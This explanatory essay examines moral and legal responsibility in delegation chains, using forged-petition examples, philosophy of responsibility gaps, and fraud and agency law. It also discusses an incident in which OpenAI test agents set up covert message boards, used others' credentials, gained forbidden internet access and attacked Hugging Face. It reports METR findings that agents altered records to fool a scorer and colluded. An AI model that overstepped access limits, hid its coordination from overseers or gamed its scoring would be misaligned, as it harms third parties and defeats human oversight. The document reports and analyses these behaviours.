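METR's numbers are approximate because three researchers had only six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they had to leave most of the reading to AI analysts. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attacking agents. An unreleased research model ran the rest. One analyst described a deceptive submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. Another suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission. METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential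 details.

### Warnings and the lawsuit

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that it should never have happened. It blamed the models' habit of cheating for better scores, their persistence with impossible tasks, their unauthorised communication and their readiness to adopt goals from one another. It also found fault with its own safeguards. The monitoring it used elsewhere was not running on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate in hindsight, by running the system on old records.

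There had been warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using OpenAI's software store as an improvised message board. OpenAI reports that the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's repair also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

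California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law, and he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

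*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The warnings support part of this claim. Staff had seen agents communicate without permission and reach the internet, so it was easy to predict that agents would break out again. An attack on another company was harder to predict, because what OpenAI says its staff noticed mostly concerned OpenAI's own systems. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

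### How far AI agents resemble people in a chain

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that groups of AI agents often fail in the same ways as human teams, and may do so more often. But similar failures can have different causes, so a remedy that works for human teams may not work for AI agents.

People cheat more readily through others partly because they feel less responsible. Nobody has shown that AI agents have such a feeling, though some of what they write resembles it. One agent in the July attack found exposed credentials, considered reporting them and concluded that this was not its task. But models learn from human writing, so they may repeat people's excuses without having the feelings behind them. Agents have also misbehaved when no other agent seems to have encouraged them. OpenAI reports that in May an agent that couldn't find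 a file searched for it with somebody else's Hugging Face credential. To find out how much the other agents mattered, researchers would have to compare the same model in the same position with and without peers.

*Fear of blame* doesn't apply well to AI agents either. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from humans. However, at least 20% of them showed a clear interest in altering their own records to fool the scoring program, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. The agents also practiced a form of deliberate ignorance. They warned newcomers not to look at the code that the shortcut produced for their task, because a record of having seen it might disqualify them. A sponsor who would rather not hear how a vendor finds signatures has much the same reason. The people who use AI agents, at the top of the chain, can still fear blame and try to shift it.

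AI agents aren't paid, so they can't be underpaid as the petition vendor was, but they can be given an impossible target too. An honest vendor can turn down a job that pays 40 cents a signature, whereas OpenAI concluded that its agents had lacked a safe way to give up. Some agents also ran experiments that risked ending their own attempt so that other agents could learn from the result, often after pressure from a coordinator. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why they accepted such requests.

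Missing *information* is the mechanism that carries over best to AI agents. A subagent at the end of a chain may know as little about the sponsor's limit as an overseas vendor does, and it can't call the sponsor to ask. The July attack is poor evidence for this mechanism, because the agents knew the limit and broke it anyway. Restating the limit at every hand-over would have prevented the forged table in the petition example but probably not the attack.

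Agents in a group also tend to be more alike than people in a group are. Six different firms faked responses in the net neutrality campaign, whereas about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model. A company could use a mix of models, but this helps only if they don't share the same weakness.

In the July incident, a warning also got lost in a chain of people. The staff who investigated the June alert knew that agents were using a message board, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI said in its August report that it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

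## Whether anyone is morally responsible

Nearly everyone in a delegation chain can offer some defence. In the sugar-tax petition, the vendor can complain that 40 cents was never enough to pay for a real signature, the marketing company can point out that it forged nothing, and the sponsor had never heard of either of them. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this difficulty in governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*.

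Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart later gave a stricter definition in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They say the problem arises only when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual responsible. The 40-cent petition doesn't meet this definition, because the marketing company could see that the price it set was too low. The later version, in which three intermediaries each keep an ordinary 20%, comes closer. If none of the three knew what a signature costs or what the others kept, it is hard to blame any one of them, even though together they made it impossible to do the job honestly.

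These firms may count as a group even though they share no aim. Van de Poel and colleagues include people who have no common aim but whom one could reasonably expect to organise themselves to prevent a harm. The three intermediaries could have told one another what they were keeping, though businesses seldom like to do that. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers are too quick to conclude that a group is responsible and its members are not. In the petition case, a closer look at the members would at least raise the question of why no intermediary asked what a signature costs.

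Responsibility diffusion concerns what people feel, whereas the problem of many hands concerns whom one can fairly blame, whatever they feel. A marketing manager who sets an impossible price and feels no guilt may be an example of diffusion, but it is clear whom to blame. Another intermediary may take every sensible precaution and still feel guilty about the forgeries. The two problems often occur together because, according to *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, people tend to play down the ethics of their own acts when several people are involved.

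In 1980, Thompson rejected both simply blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) gives some reasons. A leader who announces "I accept full responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and the announcement often ends the search for anyone else responsible. Blaming only the group treats its members as all equally guilty or all equally innocent, and any penalty still falls on individuals.

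Thompson prefers to ask who is responsible for the particular failures that contributed to a harm. Perhaps nobody caused all the damage from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but investigators can often find out who skipped a particular safety precaution. In Thompson's view, people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped to cause it, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Thompson admits that this may not account for all of the harm, which can be far greater than the individuals' combined wrongdoing.

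### The case against the principal

With a condition about cost added, Thompson's criteria yield an argument for blaming a principal who never ordered any misconduct:

1. The principal set the terms on which the agent worked.
2. The principal could have foreseen that those terms would probably lead to misconduct.
3. The principal could have prevented the misconduct at a reasonable cost.
4. The principal had no adequate excuse.
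5. Therefore the principal is partly to blame for the misconduct.

In the original petition, where a real signature costs $2.00, the argument gives different results for different links.

| | Terms it set | Did they make forgery foreseeable? | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | $3.00 a signature, real people only | No | Telephone some of the signers |
| Consultant | $2.20, with the same limit | No | Ask what the vendor would get |
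| Advocacy firm | $1.20, with a vaguer limit | Yes, if it knew what canvassing costs | Pass on more of its $2.20 |
| Marketing company | 40 cents, with no limit | Yes | Turn the job down |

The marketing company would have lost 80 cents a signature, or $80,000, by turning the job down. It could make that money only by paying a price that no honest vendor could accept, so it was reasonable to expect the company to give it up. The advocacy firm is in nearly the same position if it knew what canvassing costs, as a firm that sells petition campaigns should. The sponsor's terms gave no warning, so the argument against the sponsor fails at the second premise unless the sponsor had seen a warning sign elsewhere.

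The fourth premise leaves room for excuses. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* gives a common test, under which ignorance plausibly excuses people who did not know, and could not have known, what their action would cause. A sponsor who made sensible enquiries but believed a skilful lie may be excused under this test. A principal who deliberately avoided finding out does not meet it, because they could have known.

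Commercial pressure is usually a poor excuse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pressed the credit rating agencies to give high ratings to the securities they wanted to sell, and this business brought in nearly half of the revenue at one agency, Moody's. Thompson still holds the agencies responsible because they could have lowered the ratings, as they eventually did. A marketing company near bankruptcy deserves more sympathy than a rich one, but its difficulties don't give it the right to have other people's names forged.

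### Free choice, hindsight and endless checking

The vendor can be entirely to blame for forging the names without reducing the marketing company's blame. Someone might accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion because the vendor's manager, an adult who could have refused, chose freely. Many people feel that such a choice removes the responsibility of everyone who acted earlier. But responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", as the philosopher Michael Zimmerman wrote in a passage that Kiener (2024) quotes in *AI and Responsibility*. If two assassins fire fatal shots at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the murder.

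The petition forgeries required both the low price and the vendor's decision, whereas either assassin's bullet would have killed on its own. Kiener notes that theories of causation differ on whether such partial causes make people more or less responsible than the two assassins. On either view, each party has some responsibility. Bartling and Fischbacher's formula does divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100%, but they designed it to predict whom people punish, and people may punish unfairly.

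The objection is right that forging 80,000 names is normally worse than buying them carelessly. But the vendor's choice was unsurprising, because a price that honest vendors refuse tends to attract dishonest ones, and this weakens the objection.

Hindsight is a more serious worry, because warning signs look clearer after a scandal than before it. Thompson replies that an executive need not have foreseen the exact act, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take reasonable precautions. A judge can also consider only what people knew at the time. The marketing company could have done its sums on the day it placed the order, and some analysts at the rating agencies knew before the crash that they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities.

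Suppose another marketing company offers the same terms, at 40 cents, and its vendor honestly delivers 20,000 signatures and admits the shortfall. Anyone who would also call that offer reckless is not relying on hindsight. The second company is just as careless, although it has no forgery to answer for. Someone who objects only when the signatures turn out to be forged should reconsider whether the principal could have foreseen the forgery.

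The duty to check is limited, because the third premise requires only precautions at a reasonable cost. It need not extend to an endless series of people checking the sponsor's checker. Nor does a sample have to grow with the job. If one signature in five is false, the chance that 20 randomly chosen signatures are all genuine is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, whether the petition has 1,000 signatures or 100,000. Reaching the people may be harder than choosing them. At the 3% reply rate that the Southern California air district got, a sponsor would have to contact nearly 700 people to hear from 20.

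Thompson accepts that if each overseer repeats the work of the one below, the series has no natural end, and recommends giving the overseer a different job. After the financial crisis, the US Senate approved a plan for an independent board to choose which agency rated each new bond, though the plan was left out of the final law. The board would have stopped banks from shopping for an agency that gave them the rating they wanted, without checking the ratings itself. Similarly, a sponsor could choose the petition's auditor itself and leave the auditing to the auditor.

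### A machine in the vendor's place

Suppose the marketing company instead buys a machine that behaves exactly as the vendor would have. It costs 40 cents a signature, and when it can't find enough people willing to sign, it makes up the remaining signatures. The company knows as much about the machine as it knew about the vendor.

All four premises are still true of the company, so it is at least as much to blame as before. Zimmerman's point about the pie makes it hard to argue that the company is now more to blame, though many people will feel that it is, because nobody else chose to forge anything. The company offered the same price, knew the same facts and got the same result in both cases. If it deserves so much blame when it uses a machine, it probably deserved as much when it used the vendor, and people overlooked this only because the vendor was also guilty.

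A principal who had grounds for trusting a worker's decency could fairly reply that hiring a person involves some of that trust, which nobody places in a machine. A company that offered 40 cents for something that costs $2.00 had very little reason for such trust.

Some of the blame might belong to the machine's maker. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the traditional rule that the user is responsible for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. So if the maker sold the petition machine as recording only real consent, the maker bears much of the blame. If the manual warned that the machine invents names when it falls short, the marketing company does. The maker is in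 effect another link in the chain, and the four premises apply to it too. It designed the machine and could have tested it with an impossible target before selling it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that the traditional rule for assigning responsibility breaks down for machines that learn. The rule rests on the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. A manual gives the user control by describing what the machine will do, but it cannot do this for a machine that changes its own behaviour after delivery.

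In one of Matthias's examples, an executive misses an important meeting after waiting half an hour for a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. The lift learns by trial and error, so it must sometimes make mistakes to improve, and its manufacturer cannot predict them. Users often cannot supervise such machines either, because the machines work too fast or have information the users lack. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give these machines up. If nobody has enough control over them, it is unfair to hold anybody responsible for what they do, and this lack of anyone to hold responsible is the *responsibility gap*.

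The marketing company could use this argument in its defence, since it had no way of knowing which names the machine would invent, or whether it would invent any on this job. Matthias rejects the reply that one can predict such machines statistically, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not rule out an error. His objection is reasonable when errors are rare and small. But if the machine forges names on nine jobs out of ten, not knowing which names it will choose is no excuse, just as not knowing who will be hit does not excuse someone who fires a gun into a crowd.

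Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, generalizes this objection. If an engineer builds an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict and deploys it without trying to reduce the risks, she is plainly to blame when it injures bystanders, however autonomous it is. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Those who believe in the gap must then explain what conduct would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused the harm but is blameless when an autonomous one does. Königs thinks they haven't done so, though he doesn't rule out such gaps.

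The supervisor with gambling debts suggests a partial answer. When he forged the sheets, he was to blame and his principals were not. Suppose a machine does his job and also forges the sheets, even though the price is fair, the deadline is generous and its maker has tested it thoroughly. Then nobody is to blame, because the machine has replaced the only person who behaved badly, not because its autonomy excuses anyone's bad conduct.

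Critics disagree about how much this matters. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates any such gap, and Königs thinks any gaps that do occur are little cause for worry. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) even argues that they are sometimes welcome. Matthias himself observed that society already accepts some accidents as nobody's fault and shares the cost. A few blameless forgeries could perhaps be treated this way. But if a company uses the machine for a second petition after the first went wrong, it has been warned and can no longer call the result an accident.

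Kiener argues that AI creates too much responsibility, using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be wrong to dismiss it as bad luck. He owes the parents an explanation because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. In Kiener's view, everyone who contributes to such a harm is answerable in this sense, including many of the people who build, test, sell and use an AI system.

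This would make every company in the petition chain answerable, along with the machine's manufacturer. Kiener sees a dilemma because there may be too many people to question, but picking out a few would be arbitrary. Thompson recounts a similar problem in the official American inquiry into the financial crisis, where the majority named so many culprits that the dissenting members complained, "When everything is important, nothing is". The problem is much smaller for the petition, where an investigator could question four companies and a manufacturer in a few weeks. Being answerable also doesn't mean being to blame. Kiener would assign blame only once the explanations reveal a fault, which may not satisfy someone who insists that a harm must have a culprit.

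### Blaming the nearest human

People can also respond to a gap by blaming someone who doesn't deserve it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title for cases in which people wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had little control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC's description of Elish's work, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

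Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) uses airline pilots as an example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of its flight, but American regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout, and courts have upheld this. This makes some sense, because pilots have real authority over the aircraft and responsibility gives them a reason to stay alert. But it is unfair to judge a pilot who had partial control for a few confusing seconds as if the pilot had been flying the whole time.

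An AI agent could put a junior employee of the marketing company in the same position. Suppose the agent compiles the 100,000 signatures and the employee has an hour to approve the file. At five seconds a signature, the employee can look at 720 of them, or 0.7%. When the forgeries are discovered, the company announces that a member of staff approved the file without following procedure. That may be true, but the employee did not set the price, the target or the deadline, and could not have checked the file properly in an hour. The four-premise argument supports holding the managers who designed the job morally responsible.

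The vendor in the original petition had control and chose to forge, so it is not a moral crumple zone, even if everyone above it is eager to blame it. The people most at risk of becoming one are those whose approval is only a formality. In Oexl and Grossman's experiment, receivers punished even a delegate whose only options were unfair, so an honest clerk cannot count on the public to notice how little choice the clerk had.

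Adding a human reviewer is a doubtful way to close the responsibility gap. Matthias discussed a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist, and pointed out that nobody would need the machine if a specialist were available to check every diagnosis. A reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to disagree with the machine gives the company someone to blame without making the result safer.

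### Consequences that fall on others

Even when an AI agent plainly did the forging, nobody can call it to account as they would a person. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) gives the example of a scientist who could make a failed physics simulation run to the end by loosening a check that had revealed a real error. The scientist knows that colleagues may find out and that this could end their career, and this knowledge influences the decision. An AI agent given the same job has no career to lose. Its operators can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but that is a repair to a product, and the serious consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*.

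The argument doesn't assume that people are more honest than machines, or that machines are or aren't conscious. An obvious objection is that nobody tries to hold an autopilot accountable, because holding the airline and the manufacturer accountable is enough. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but points out that people can know who will pay after a failure without knowing what will prevent it. An airline's fear of a lawsuit affects an autopilot only if it leads the airline to test the autopilot, restrict it and provide a way to switch it off.

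Future AI systems might care about their own survival or reputation, in which case penalties might deter them. DeBardeleben accepts this possibility but doubts that building such systems would make anyone safer, since a system that fears being shut down has a reason to resist it and to hide its faults.

People and AI agents probably differ less in what they stand to lose at the bottom of a delegation chain than in a national laboratory. LCX paid only cents for each forged consent, and a small vendor overseas may risk even less. AI agents can also respond to the prospect of being caught, as two models in Ozer and Nti's experiment did, although they had nothing to lose. DeBardeleben's distinction between predicting a consequence and bearing it still matters, because the other models that cheated did not respond to that prospect.

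For the same reason, DeBardeleben objects to saying that the models behind the Hugging Face attack "went rogue". After OpenAI's containment failed, the agents were still pursuing the goal it had given them. This objection is incomplete, because the agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. But knowing a limit does not make an AI agent blameworthy, so the moral question is about the company. OpenAI set the terms and could have switched on the monitoring it used elsewhere, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise, that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack on another company.

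## Who is liable in law

A principal's legal liability may be much greater or smaller than their moral blame. Much depends on what a prosecutor or claimant has to prove about the principal. Some rules require proof that the principal knew of the misconduct, while others require only that the principal employed the wrongdoer or took too few precautions. The details vary between countries and American states, so applying the rules to the sugar-tax petition shows how they work but doesn't predict a verdict.

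### Knowledge and wilful blindness

Rules that require actual knowledge protect principals best. Letitia James, for example, did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law, because she lacked evidence of direct knowledge. Under such rules, a principal can avoid liability by not finding out. American courts deal with this through *wilful blindness*, a doctrine that treats some people who avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

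The leading definition comes from the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, supplied deep fryers to the American company Sunbeam. It designed them by buying a fryer from its competitor SEB's foreign range and copying everything except the cosmetic features. The SEB fryer had no American patent markings because it was made for sale abroad. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

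SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent. The claim required knowledge, and SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before SEB sued Sunbeam, one of those companies. The Supreme Court still ruled for SEB, by eight votes to one, because it treated wilful blindness as knowledge. It held that defendants are wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence, which are lesser faults.

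| State of mind | What it requires | Example from the petition |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful blindness | Believing that forgery is highly probable and acting to avoid confirming it | The consultant expects forgeries and stops an employee from phoning the signers |
| Recklessness | Knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk | The marketing company realises that 40 cents may be too little and orders anyway |
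| Negligence | Failing to know of a risk that one should have known about | The advocacy firm never compares its price with the cost of canvassing |

A lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard, the National Law Review explains, because a known risk was not enough and because someone can be indifferent without actively trying to avoid the truth. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that even wilful blindness is not the knowledge the statute required.

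The test is hard to meet in a delegation chain because it requires deliberate action, and a sponsor three hand-overs away can stay ignorant by doing nothing. The dictators in Dana and colleagues' experiment who did not press the button would probably not count as wilfully blind, because they took no action and the coin toss had made harm only 50% likely. A consultant who expects forgery and tells the advocacy firm "I don't want to know how you do it" has at least taken some action to stay ignorant.

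Pentalpha's letter from its lawyer was no more useful than a vendor's routine assurance, because Pentalpha had kept the one fact that mattered from him. The judges could see no motive for this except to be able to deny knowledge later. A sponsor that orders an audit of its petition but hides the vendor's price from the auditor might face the same problem.

Wilful blindness is a criminal law doctrine that the Supreme Court first applied to a civil patent case in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggests that the ruling may also set the standard for federal crimes that require knowledge.

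### Employees and contractors

In Britain and the United States, an employer generally has to compensate people whom an employee wrongs in the course of the job, whether or not the employer knew about the act, and sometimes even if the employer had forbidden it. If a clerk at the petition vendor copies names to meet a daily quota, the vendor will normally be liable.

A customer is generally not liable for wrongs committed by an *independent contractor*, a business that decides for itself how to do the work. The usual justification is that the customer doesn't control the work, and that the contractor can buy insurance and include the cost in its price. The insurance argument is weak for a vendor that gets 40 cents a signature, since that price doesn't even cover the work.

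The contractor rule has several exceptions. Some legal duties stay with the customer no matter who does the work. A customer can also be liable for carelessly choosing a bad contractor, though American courts developed that rule mainly for physical injuries, so it may not help somebody whose name appears on a petition. A contractor may also be an agent in the legal sense, which means someone who acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Economists use the word more broadly. A principal can also become liable for an act it never authorised by knowingly accepting it afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*.

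The test of control gives sponsors an incentive to supervise their vendors less. A sponsor that trains the vendor's canvassers, approves their scripts and listens to their calls is doing what a careful principal should, but it also gives a court more reason to treat the vendor as its legal agent. The sponsor would be legally safer if it only emailed the vendor a target and a deadline.

### The British duty to prevent fraud

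Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation in the United Kingdom can commit a crime by failing to prevent somebody else's fraud. Prosecutors have to prove that a person associated with the organisation committed the fraud and meant to benefit the organisation or, in some circumstances, its clients. They don't have to show that directors or senior managers ordered the fraud or knew about it, according to the Home Office's guidance on the offence, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024). The organisation has a defence if its procedures for preventing fraud were reasonable.

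An organisation counts as large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. The penalty for failing to prevent fraud is a fine. Individual managers cannot be convicted of this offence, but anyone who helped commit the fraud can still be prosecuted for helping.

Employees, agents and subsidiaries are automatically associated persons. So is anyone else while providing services "for or on behalf of" the organisation, even without a direct contract. The offence can therefore cover a subcontractor the sponsor has never heard of, and it probably covers a petition vendor that approaches the public on the sponsor's behalf. It doesn't cover businesses that only sell goods or provide services *to* the organisation, such as outside accountants or, probably, a firm that sells the campaign a mailing list.

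The fraudster can act mainly for personal gain. In the Home Office's example, a salesperson misleads customers to earn more commission. A court can infer an intention to benefit the employer, because the commission depends on the employer's sales. The petition vendor's fee similarly depends on how many signatures it delivers for the sponsor.

An organisation that uses the defence must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were reasonable or that it was reasonable to have none. The Home Office accepts that a company at the top of a chain usually controls only its relationship with its direct contractor. It suggests that the company vet this contractor, put suitable terms in the contract, and ask the contractor to do the same with the next firm.

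The petition sponsor could have followed this advice and still received 80,000 forgeries, because the limit in its contract disappeared further down the chain. However, the Home Office warns that following its guidance may not be enough if a business faces unusual risks that it hasn't dealt with. Paying per signature for work done four hand-overs away looks like such a risk.

By August 2026, nearly a year after the offence took effect, nobody had publicly used it. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) says this is unsurprising because large corporate fraud investigations take years. A similar offence for tax evasion, which Parliament created in 2017, supports that explanation. Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025) reports that the first prosecution of a company for that offence, a Stockport accountancy firm, came in August 2025.

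The best guide to the fraud offence for now may be the older offence of failing to prevent bribery, on which it is modelled. The manufacturer Ultra Electronics had used intermediaries to pursue public contracts in Oman and Algeria. In 2018 it reported its own suspicions of corruption to the Serious Fraud Office, and in May 2026 a judge approved a deferred prosecution agreement. Ultra accepted responsibility for failing to prevent bribery and agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs. Trowers & Hamlins' *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics* (2026) stresses that prosecutors did not need to show that senior managers were involved. But Ultra had reported itself, and New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) notes that the agreement was the first of its kind in five years, so a company that keeps quiet may think it will probably escape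 prosecution.

A second British change, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it easier to convict a company of crimes that its senior people commit. Clifford Chance expects that prosecutors will often prefer this route, because it covers more kinds of crime and doesn't require an intention to benefit the company. It would help in a case like Wells Fargo, where executives were involved, but it does little when a distant vendor commits the crime and the sponsor's managers commit none.

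### Text messages for the Navy

An American case shows how several of these rules apply to one chain. The US Navy hired an advertising agency, Campbell-Ewald, which proposed texting possible recruits. The Navy approved, but only for people who had "opted in" to marketing messages, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016). Campbell-Ewald hired another company, Mindmatics, which sent the messages in 2006. One reached Jose Gomez. Courthouse News reports that the campaign was for people aged 18 to 24, but Gomez was nearly 40 and said he had never agreed to receive such texts.

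Gomez sued Campbell-Ewald under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, for himself and other recipients in the same position. The act restricts sending automated texts to people who haven't consented, and lets each recipient claim $500 a message, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing. Campbell-Ewald offered Gomez $1,503 a message, slightly more than he could have won at trial, and he turned it down. The texts went to more than 100,000 people, so if none had consented, damages at $500 each would come to over $50 million.

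The federal district court ruled for Campbell-Ewald without a trial, holding that the agency, as a government contractor, shared the Navy's immunity from lawsuits.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed this in 2014, as summarised in Justia's *Gomez v. Campbell-Ewald Co* (2014). The judges rejected the immunity defence and a free speech argument, and held that the settlement offer had not ended the case. They also held that the act allows *vicarious liability*, liability for what somebody else did. Campbell-Ewald could therefore be liable for texts that Mindmatics sent, if Mindmatics was legally its agent.

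The Supreme Court upheld the appeals court in 2016 by six votes to three. It agreed that a refused offer doesn't end a lawsuit, so a company can't stop a large case by offering to pay off the one person who brought it. It also held that a contractor has no immunity when it violates "both federal law and the Government's explicit instructions" (quoted by JD Supra). Justia's *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) adds that the Navy had authorised messages only to people who had opted in.

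These rulings allowed Gomez to continue with the case, but they did not establish that Campbell-Ewald had broken the law. He had to connect Campbell-Ewald with Mindmatics through the law of agency, but he didn't have to prove that Campbell-Ewald knew about the missing consent, since knowledge affected only the size of the award. The British fraud offence would not have helped him, because an unwanted text message is not in itself a fraud.

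If the Navy had set no limit and asked only for messages to 100,000 young people, Campbell-Ewald could have argued more plausibly that it had done what the government authorised. The Navy was immune from the claim because it is part of the government. A private sponsor would not be immune, although a clear written limit might help it show that it never authorised the messages.

### The broadband companies under each rule

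The companies behind the net neutrality campaign would have fared quite differently under these rules.

| Rule | What must be shown about the funders | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | They knew that their vendors were forging comments | Not liable on the published evidence |
| Wilful blindness | They thought it highly probable and acted to avoid confirming it | Probably not liable |
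| Liability for employees | They employed the forgers | Not liable |
| Liability for legal agents | The forgers acted for them and under their control, or they knowingly accepted the forgeries | Doubtful |
| A duty like the British one | They failed to take reasonable precautions against a fraud meant to benefit them | Possibly liable |
| Strict liability for sponsors | They paid for the campaign | Liable |

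The organisers' emails about the press reports show that they knew somebody was forging comments. For wilful blindness, a court would also need evidence that they thought their own vendors were probably responsible and took steps to avoid finding out. Ignoring the reports looks more like the indifference that the Supreme Court considered insufficient. An email telling staff not to phone the supposed commenters would be evidence of such steps, but no such email is known.

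The British offence could not apply to an American campaign in 2017 with no apparent connection to Britain. Under a similar American law, months of ignored warnings would make it hard for the funders to argue that they had taken reasonable precautions. But prosecutors would also have to persuade a court that LCX meant to benefit its customers. That might be difficult, because LCX's clearest fraud was against those customers, who paid for consent that didn't exist. Prosecutors could argue that the sponsor wanted a large number of comments and that LCX's fee depended on supplying them. The sponsor would reply that it had paid for real comments and was cheated.

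That reply might help an intermediary more. Under the British rules, an organisation is not liable for failing to prevent a fraud meant to benefit its *clients* if it was itself a victim. Damage to its reputation doesn't make it a victim, but paying for worthless records of consent might. Negligence would be a greater danger to the intermediary that had received the same 100,000 names a year earlier for a different campaign.

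### When the vendor cannot pay

Economists call a wrongdoer *judgment-proof* if it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes, as the petition vendor does. Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that this can lead the wrongdoer to take too little care. Making the sponsor liable addresses this because the sponsor can pay for the harm and also chooses the price, the deadline and the first intermediary.

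In the earlier example, the sponsor expected to lose $25,000 by not checking its petition and $82,000 by checking. If it also had to pay $15 to each of 80,000 people whose names were found to be forged, or $1.2 million in total, exposure would cost it $1.7 million instead of $500,000. With a 50% chance of forgery and a 10% chance of exposure, not checking would have an expected cost of $85,000, slightly more than checking. At $500 a name, the amount in the law on text messages, checking would be worthwhile even if the chance of exposure were only 0.5%.

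A liable sponsor also has a reason to find out how much of its money reaches the vendor. It may hire the vendor directly, or require the vendor to carry insurance or post a bond. A court does not have to decide what the sponsor knew, and the sponsor no longer saves money by staying ignorant.

The main objection to strict liability is that it punishes careful firms. A sponsor may pay a fair price, choose a respected vendor, phone a sample of the signers and still be fooled by a skilful forger. It then owes as much for each forged name as a sponsor that took no precautions. Defenders can answer that the careful sponsor will pay much less often, and that if it doesn't pay, the loss falls on the people whose names were forged, who had even less chance of preventing the fraud. This argument works well for compensation but poorly for criminal penalties, because the public takes a criminal penalty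 to mean that the sponsor did something wrong. For fines, it makes more sense to allow a defence of reasonable precautions.

Sponsors might also respond by making the work harder to trace. They could keep fewer records, use more intermediaries, or fund a new association that runs the campaign and owns almost nothing. The association would then be as judgment-proof as the vendor. Because of its size threshold, the British offence does not cover a small organisation, even one financed by large companies. A legislature could extend liability to whoever supplied the money, but small donors to an honest campaign might then be afraid to give. It could instead require insurance from anyone paid to collect signatures or comments. That would not make donors liable, and insurers would have their own reason to ask how a vendor can work for 40 cents.

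### AI agents and the law

If the vendor is an AI agent, it can't be sued, so a claim has to be against the people or companies that made or used it. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

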